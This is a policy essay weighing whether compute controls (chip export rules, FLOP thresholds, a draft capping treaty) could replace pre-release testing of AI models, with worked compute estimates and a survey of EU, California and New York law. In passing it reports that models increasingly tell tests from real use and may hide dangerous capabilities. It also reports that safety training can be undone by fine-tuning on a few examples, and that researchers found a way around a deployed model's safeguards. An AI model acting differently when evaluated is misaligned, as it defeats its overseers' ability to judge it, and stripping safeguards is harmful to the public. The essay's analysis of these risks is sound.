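# Training-compute controls as a substitute for evaluating AI models before release

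## What do compute controls and release gates each control?

Compute controls limit who may obtain or use the computing power needed to train large AI models, or attach conditions to its use. Governments mainly use two kinds. Export controls restrict which countries and companies may buy advanced chips. Compute thresholds apply extra legal requirements to a model or its developer when training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A release gate requires a finished model to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before its developer releases it.

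Proposals to replace release gates with compute controls mostly concern models that developers publish for anyone to download. Whether the substitution works depends a good deal on when each tool applies in a model's life cycle.

### From raw text to a released model

A large language model turns inputs into outputs using a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages in a model's development and use, from data collection to monitoring after release.

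Developers first gather and clean the data. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters whenever it gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on selected examples and rewards it for good answers (reinforcement learning). Post-training needs less computing power but a lot of human labour. Developers usually alternate it with testing until the model meets their specifications, so evaluation starts well before release. They then build the model into a product with filters and tools, release it, and keep updating it.

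Compute controls apply before pre-training. That stage uses a large number of chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as particularly sensitive to policies on access to computing resources. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that developers plan such expensive runs carefully, so they can estimate the number of operations before they start. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or its data. Nobody can test the model at this point because it does not exist yet, so a compute control relies on a forecast that a big run will probably produce a capable model, which may be dangerous.

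A release gate applies once there is a model to test, and how it should be tested depends on the kind of release. If the model will stay on the developer's servers, testers can reasonably leave its filters and refusals in place. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that this is too lenient for a model that strangers will download and retrain. It says testers should retrain the model themselves, with full access to the weights, and measure how dangerous a well-resourced outsider could make it.

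Some developers already run such checks without being legally required to. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with its best closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points lower, and other leading open-weight models of the time did about as well. The comparison with other open models matters because a release adds little risk if people can already download an equivalent model. The same comparison also makes each further release easier to justify, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up.

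Compute controls and release gates can be used in sequence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives starting a large training run and releasing a model as examples of the few decisions from which most of the risk could stem. It proposes using a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then using measured capabilities to decide which safety measures a model needs. Heim and Koessler recommend the same approach (Leonie Koessler co-wrote both papers). Substituting compute controls for evaluations goes further, because safety measures would then have to be decided from compute as well.

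### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one basic calculation on numbers with decimals. The standard estimate goes back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

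The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model produces its prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training procedure works out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4 more. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a study of how researchers extrapolate from small training runs, uses the same accounting.

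A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. The run would therefore occupy about 32,000 of these chips for a week, or about 2,600 for twelve weeks, and longer in practice because clusters fall short of the rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate a price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, which would put the rented compute for this run at a little over $4 million. They call the chip price behind that estimate rather optimistic, and the estimate leaves out staff and all the experiments before the final training run.

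The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies the formula to published models, including Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The result is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-8B has less than a twelfth as many parameters as the hypothetical model above, but its training took more than a quarter as much compute because it was trained on much more text.

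The formula is rough but good enough for this purpose. It ignores some of the computation needed to relate distant words to one another, but *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared it with a more detailed count for models of several sizes and found only small differences. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token, the formula counts only those active parameters.

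Reinforcement learning is harder to include in a count of training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts it separately, at about 10 operations per parameter for each token the model generates. This covers a forward pass to generate the token, a forward pass through a reference model, and the usual 6 operations per parameter to learn from it.

Whether to include such later training in the total is still disputed. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. They acknowledged that post-training enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their advice made sense at the time, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from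 extra computing while the model is in use. A rule that counts only pre-training therefore now misses more of what makes a model capable.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Developers release models in two basic ways. A closed model stays on machines that the developer controls, and customers reach it through an app or a paid interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters.

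*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a closed model can still do after launch: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke accounts, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model. The host can do none of this to a copy that somebody has downloaded. Whoever has the copy can remove the safety training, combine the model with others and pass on the result, and the developer may never find out. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once they are published, which is the reason for testing before publication.

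A closed model can be recalled very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

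Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Amazon researchers later reportedly found a way around them, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a recall, but relaunched the model with a new filter that, by Anthropic's measurement, blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the flawed one can keep using it.

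Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so ordinary users cannot do much with them directly. This only partly limits the danger, because one professional team can strip the safeguards and upload a version that many others then use.

### Four tests for a substitute

To replace release gates, compute controls have to work at least as well. Reach, timing, discrimination and durability are four tests that help to judge this, and either tool can fail any of them.

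Timing is whether the tool acts before the irreversible step, which for an open-weight model is the upload. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing the company required. 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didnt get a safety test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back online. Microsoft had a release gate, but an oversight let the model through. Compute controls do well on timing because they act months before there is anything to upload.

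Compute has a basic weakness in discrimination, the ability to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Heim and Koessler describe compute as correlated with a model's error rate in training, error rate with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Two developers could each spend 6 × 10^24 FLOP on nearly the same text, with only one filtering out hazardous biology. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences available, so the two models could differ a great deal in how much they help a would-be poisoner, despite their identical FLOP counts. Tests can also miss dangerous models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use, in which case a dangerous capability might not show up in the results.

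Durability is whether the tool still works as methods improve. Suppose a government sets a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which covers the model in the worked example. If a better training method then delivers the same capability from half the tokens, the next such model needs only 3 × 10^24 FLOP and falls below the threshold, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, has increased. A release gate's decision can also become outdated, particularly for open weights, because the model stays the same while the techniques for misusing it improve. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have undone some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge by retraining it on as few as ten unrelated examples. A tester who had relied on such a method would have passed a model that was not safe to publish.

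Reach is whether the tool binds the developer in question. The order against Fable 5 was a recall, neither a compute control nor a release gate, but it illustrates the problem of reach. Financial Express reports that, in Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The US government could switch off the American model in an afternoon but had no comparable way to switch off the Chinese one.

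Release gates have the same problem, and open weights make it much worse. Z.AI did hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3. According to the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, vetted security partners examined the model first, access then widened through an interface, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. A release gate would require something similar. But if Z.AI had decided to publish the weights on the first day, a US or EU gate would not have stopped the upload. A government can forbid domestic companies to host a foreign model and hinder the developer's business in its country, but anyone can still download the files. The developer may still need chips from abroad, though, and a foreign government can have some control over those.

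## Why would compute controls replace release gates?

A government that cannot stop a foreign company from uploading a model may still be able to stop it from buying chips. The case for replacing release gates with compute controls starts from that difference. As a numbered argument, it runs:

1. A release gate binds only developers who submit to it, or whom a government can force to.
2. Tests can miss dangerous capabilities.
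3. Nobody can recall published weights, so one missed capability or one ungated upload is permanent.
4. Training a highly capable model takes a very large amount of compute.
5. Authorities can detect compute, withhold it and count it, and only a few firms make the chips.
6. Governments should therefore control compute, and need not require tests before release.

The steps in this argument come from different authors, most of whom would not endorse the last step. Half of the argument is about the weaknesses of testing, which support compute controls only if the controls do better in the same cases.

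### Why chips are easier to control than models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through compute. Building AI takes data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Compute is also excludable, since a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, and quantifiable, since regulators can count operations and check what developers report. A handful of firms dominate the chip supply chain.

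*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the specialized memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has begun to build its own supply chain.

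This gives compute controls an advantage in reach, because a developer that needs Nvidia's chips has to deal with the US government. The advantage lasts only as long as the developer can't get enough computing power some other way, and Sastry and colleagues expect people to try. They also warn about better algorithms and about narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. They recommend compute-based controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, and say that dangerous small-scale uses will require other approaches.

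The weaknesses of testing support replacing release gates with compute controls less than they seem to. Tests miss things, which is a reason to leave a margin of safety. A compute limit provides that margin if it is low enough to stop the dangerous models that tests would miss, but a limit that low also stops many harmless ones. The reason to have a release gate is that published weights can't be recalled. That is just as true of a dangerous model trained below the compute limit, which could be released untested if there were no gate.

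### A treaty that caps training runs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their document is a full draft treaty, led by the United States and China, and it is the strongest version of the case for controlling compute first. The main limits are:

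| What the limit applies to | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| A training run | Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| A group of connected chips | More than 16 Nvidia H100s or the equivalent | Must sit in a declared, monitored facility |

The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second under the draft's assumptions. At that rate, reaching 10^22 FLOP takes a little over a week and reaching 10^24 takes two years. People with unmonitored chips could therefore do small training runs, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

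These limits are very strict. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. By the estimate in the previous section, even the small Qwen3-8B would have been illegal to train. The draft sets the cap low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute.

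The drafters would rather limit capabilities than compute, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and that testing it afterwards may be too late. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when someone runs it, governments have to police its use as well as its training, which takes much more intrusive monitoring. The drafters consider this infeasible for models with published weights, so the draft leaves existing open-weight models in circulation and restricts only large amounts of further training.

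The treaty still uses evaluations. For training runs in the monitored band, developers submit their code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body can request copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model's capabilities look worrying. It can also test finished models to find out whether the FLOP limits need to change. This last use is hard to do without, because a cap is a guess about which models are dangerous, and a regulator who never tests models cannot tell when that guess is out of date.

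Models under 10^24 FLOP could keep improving if training became more efficient, so the draft also prohibits or monitors research on training efficiency, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. A country that broke the rules could face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its data centres. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this does not exist. They think partial versions would gain little time. They estimate that a pause by the US alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the US and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else did.

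The treaty's compute cap depends on a worldwide inventory of chips, a research ban, inspectors and evaluations, so the treaty gives only limited support to the idea that today's export controls or FLOP thresholds could replace testing.

Other proposals set different limits. The earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The figures collected in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) include 10^24 FLOP, from Trager and others, and 10^25, from the campaign group PauseAI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses 10^27 in its worked example, and for a model trained on another model's outputs it counts the compute of both. The highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest, which seems to me to reflect how little anyone knows about where the danger begins more than a technical disagreement.

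### Does restricting releases push the risk out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also focuses on chips in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), but out of concern for countries that cannot train large models themselves. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. For most of the others, downloading an open-weight model is one of the few ways to run capable AI on their own machines. If governments restrict such releases and offer nothing in return, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies, or suppliers outside Western regulation, where authorities see less of what they do.

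Gomes also argues that keeping weights private leaves the underlying weakness in place. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on as few as ten hostile examples could undo a model's safety training. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. This is a good reason not to treat closed models as safe, but OpenAI can still screen the examples customers submit or shut the service down.

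Gomes would therefore move governance to hardware, with chips that record large training runs and report regularly to a licensing authority. But the paper has too little evidence that restriction displaces risk to support this conclusion. Its most concrete case is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before US authorities shut it down. The smugglers were evading export controls on chips, so the case shows that hardware controls, which Gomes favors, can also be evaded. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools prohibited at work. Neither case involves a developer withholding model weights because of a test.

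Gomes does not propose dropping the tests either. Pre-release evaluations are one of several layers in the paper's scheme, and the proposed international inspectors would check that developers had completed them. One of the hardware rules would tie the models trained on the most compute to registered installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. A developer probably could not obey that rule and still let anyone download the weights and run them freely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a good argument against relying on release restrictions alone, but its reasoning implies that relying on hardware controls alone would also be a mistake.

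### What a compute figure cannot decide

Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk, capability and compute thresholds by purpose. A risk threshold sets the acceptable probability of a given level of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. An equivalent for AI might limit how far a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set the capability thresholds they base decisions on, with compute thresholds as a first filter.

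On this view, compute is unsuited to the last step of the substitution argument, because nobody can tell from a FLOP figure alone whether a model's risk is acceptable. In practice, judging that takes tests of what the model can do.

Supporters of a cap reply that if a single mistake could be fatal, a crude limit applied before training may be more useful than an accurate measurement that comes too late. I think this is a good reason to add a cap before the tests, but it is no reason to stop testing the models trained under the cap, which may be dangerous in more ordinary ways.

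### When a dangerous capability becomes cheap

The claim that dangerous models need a great deal of compute is also true only for a while. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes this point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is responding to a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner argues that if a policy aims at the frontier, meaning the strongest models at the time, regulators can concentrate on the few developers with enormous clusters. If it aims at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, the cost keeps falling after somebody first reaches it. She says that often only a couple of years pass between a task needing a world-class cluster and a high-end gaming laptop being able to do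 it.

She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Compute controls aimed at terrorists would likewise have to cover ever smaller purchases while becoming less effective.

Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, her term for the time between when a capability appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. Governments could use that time to secure power grids and hospitals, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is a limited delay in the spread of capable models, which compute controls might help with. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance through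 trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. A government that replaced testing with compute controls might still get the delay, but it would know much less about what to prepare for.

She acknowledges limits to her objection. She thinks export controls are much more realistic as a way to reduce the number of developers who can build the largest clusters. She also excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that. And she accepts that the buffer may be too short. Scher and colleagues press this last point. They expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour attackers so heavily that defence is infeasible. Where defenders would eventually win, as perhaps in cybersecurity, attackers may still have better tools for a while.

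Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, are more concerned with the burden of such controls. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened yet, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The MIRI treaty is extraordinary by the first two criteria, since it would restrict anyone with more than 16 H100s and many researchers who have never harmed anyone. But a compulsory release gate is about as extraordinary by these criteria, and Kapoor and Narayanan are also wary of licensing model releases. They are less wary of voluntary evaluations before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They regard chip export controls as a modest step but doubt that these do much to keep dangerous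 capabilities from spreading.

They worry most about escalation. If a control fails, its supporters will be tempted to ask for a stricter one, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo the whole scheme. They would rather governments invested in defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, though they admit this is difficult because many agencies and companies would have to cooperate.

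Scher and colleagues describe the same pressure from the other side, writing that without a research ban, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that a private company might otherwise build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. If that is a realistic prospect, extensive monitoring may be justified. The case is much weaker for monitoring chips to stop criminals from misusing a model they can already download.

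## Can a FLOP threshold identify the dangerous models?

The compute thresholds in current law are much milder than the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. They don't prohibit any training run, but a developer whose model crosses one takes on duties, such as notifying an authority or publishing a safety plan. A threshold only has to identify the models that warrant those duties, and it can fail by missing dangerous models or by including harmless ones.

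### What crossing the line triggers

The European Union's AI Act treats a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. It treats that much compute as a sign of "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

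The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the FLOP threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute to within 30% before the main pre-training run starts. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its FLOP count suggests, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers come close to a release gate,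 though developers do not need the Commission's approval before they publish.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer under the law. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. But Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the obligations apply only to "large" frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* defines these as developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that gave away its weights and earned little would escape most of these obligations, however much compute it had used.

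New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as any model distilled from one of these (trained on its outputs), according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause, and adopted California's approach to defining a frontier model and its $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It requires safety plans, transparency reports and, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, incident reports within 72 hours.

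Both states followed a figure from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its general threshold was also 10^26 operations, with a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about planned training runs, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The order did not require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler thought few companies would want to report having done none. As of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations.

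### Which operations count

A FLOP threshold means little without a rule for which operations count toward it. The laws differ most on how they treat computation outside the model's own training run.

| Law | Line (operations) | Later modification | Making synthetic data | Training a teacher model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Counts | Counts, unless the data are public | Does not count |
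| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Counts | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | As in California | No explicit rule | No explicit rule; the amendment removed the clause on distilled models |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Post-training counted | Did not count | Did not count |

According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's compute total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer could argue that this leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model.

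The EU has the most detailed rules for counting compute. The Commission starts from the principle that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for tests, experiments that only taught its researchers something, reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning), and the training of any parent model used in distillation.

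That last exclusion is large. Suppose the model from the first section, with 100 billion parameters and 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training, writes 100 billion tokens of private training text for a smaller model. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the text takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The smaller model's developer must count that compute, but not the compute used to train the larger model, which was 300 times as much.

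The exclusion seems to matter mainly when one company learns from another's model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that a smaller variant a developer distils from its own larger model keeps the larger model's status. This fits the Commission's view that everything a developer does after its main pre-training run belongs to the same model.

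The Commission has a different rule for outsiders who modify a model. It treats them as responsible for a new model if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed figure instead. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have covered any fine-tuning of a covered model that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Both approaches assume that modifications using little compute don't change a model much. That is a poor assumption for open-weight models, because it takes few examples to undo their safety training.

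In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for teacher models and abandoned versions. They argue that a narrower rule would give companies a reason to move compute into exempt categories. They would exclude work done purely to reduce risks, so that safety testing never pushes a model over the threshold.

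Casper and colleagues would also exempt open models that a company downloads for free from somebody else, partly because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind them. This makes the count practical, but a company could start from a strong open-weight model without counting the compute used to train it. The EU does count the compute behind existing weights that a developer builds into its own model. Casper and colleagues suggest closing one loophole by including the compute behind models that the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model and then finish training it with the count reset to zero.

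### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend FLOP thresholds for a limited role and would use tests to choose lasting safeguards. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more provisional the requirements based on it should be. Crossing a compute threshold should therefore trigger notification, evaluation and perhaps some precautionary security measures, which the developer may drop if testing reveals nothing worrying.

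Other regulators also use thresholds to decide what to examine closely. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk, it first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. This threshold saves regulators from having to examine thousands of small websites, but it doesn't mean that a platform with 44 million users is safe.

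Missing a dangerous model is worse than testing a safe one unnecessarily, which is a reason to set the threshold low. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations, so the EU's threshold covered the leading models and the American threshold was above them. They saw a case for an even lower threshold as a margin of safety, but more developers would then have to pay for evaluations that find nothing dangerous.

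They also expect the right threshold to move in both directions. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they bring small companies above it. Evidence that models above the threshold are harmless would be another reason to raise it, but that evidence has to come from testing. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, and an analysis from the California Legislature says that the state's Department of Technology will advise on redefining the scope of SB 53 from 2027.

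Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a worse guide only gradually. They doubted that post-training could lift a model past others that had used ten or a hundred times as much pre-training compute.

### How reasoning training weakened the proxy

In 2025, writers from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter jointly described three ways the link between compute and capability was weakening.

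One problem with a FLOP threshold is that some operations add far more capability than others. OpenAI's o1-high is a version of GPT-4o trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems at length. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, compared with 50%. By one estimate, this extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

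Suppose a model is pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Reasoning training that adds 10% brings the total to 9.9 × 10^24, still under the EU's threshold, although the model may now pose a greater risk of misuse.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and the writers are guessing that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The o1-high setting also lets the model compute for longer on each question, so some of the gain comes from compute used while the model is in use, which no training threshold counts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a known base model. It scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. This training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

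Compute for reasoning training was reportedly growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If that continued, reasoning training would soon make up most of a model's training compute. The EU and California include it in their compute counts, so the totals under their rules would at least rise. Nobody knows whether each operation would still improve models as much at that scale.

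The writers' second concern is compute that regulators don't count at all. Besides teacher models, they mention that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of its pre-training budget. Reward models are another large omission. OpenAI researchers credited them, together with a "universal verifier", for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A regulator could add all these items to the total, but the writers doubt this would solve the problem, because researchers don't understand well how much each kind of compute contributes or how the kinds interact.

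Capability also depends on what people connect to a model after training. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a language model access to files and other tools, which makes it a much better programmer without any further training. OpenAI's o3 also performs better with tools. A model's training FLOP count doesn't reflect these gains because it stays the same when the model gets new tools. An evaluator can measure the gains by testing the model with good tools, and can repeat the test when better ones arrive.

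### DeepSeek-R1 and the EU line

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If R1's reinforcement learning added another 20% of that, as R1-Zero's did, the total was about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

R1's estimated training compute is little more than a third of the EU's threshold. The estimate would have to be badly wrong for R1 to have exceeded it, since R1's later training would have had to use more than twice as much compute as V3's training.

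DeepSeek therefore had no automatic duty to notify the Commission, evaluate R1 for systemic risks, reduce those risks or report serious incidents. The American thresholds were higher still, at more than 25 times R1's total training compute.

Parts of the AI Act still apply to R1. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and R1 took about 36 times that much. Its developer, DeepSeek, must therefore have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from keeping technical documentation and appointing a representative in the EU, unless the model poses systemic risk. Because R1 came out before August 2025, DeepSeek has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Separate rules for sensitive uses,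 such as hiring and education, apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

R1's low FLOP count removed only the automatic presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could still have designated the model as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the quality of the training data and the number of users. But to designate a model on its capabilities, the Commission needs evidence of what the model can do, which means someone has to test it.

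R1 shows how a model can be among the strongest of its time without crossing the compute threshold meant to identify such models, though this doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous. The one-third rule adds a second gap, because someone who modified R1 would become responsible for the result only after using about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than it takes to remove the safeguards.

### Does scale measure danger?

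Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, reject the assumption behind all these thresholds. They argue that compute measures a model's scale, while the risk of weaponization depends on what the system can do, who uses it and in what setting.

Gupta and Reddie's main examples are military. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Models trained on *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin, find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither kind of model needs anything close to 10^25 FLOP. Gupta and Reddie also cite research in which a repurposed drug-discovery system generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds.

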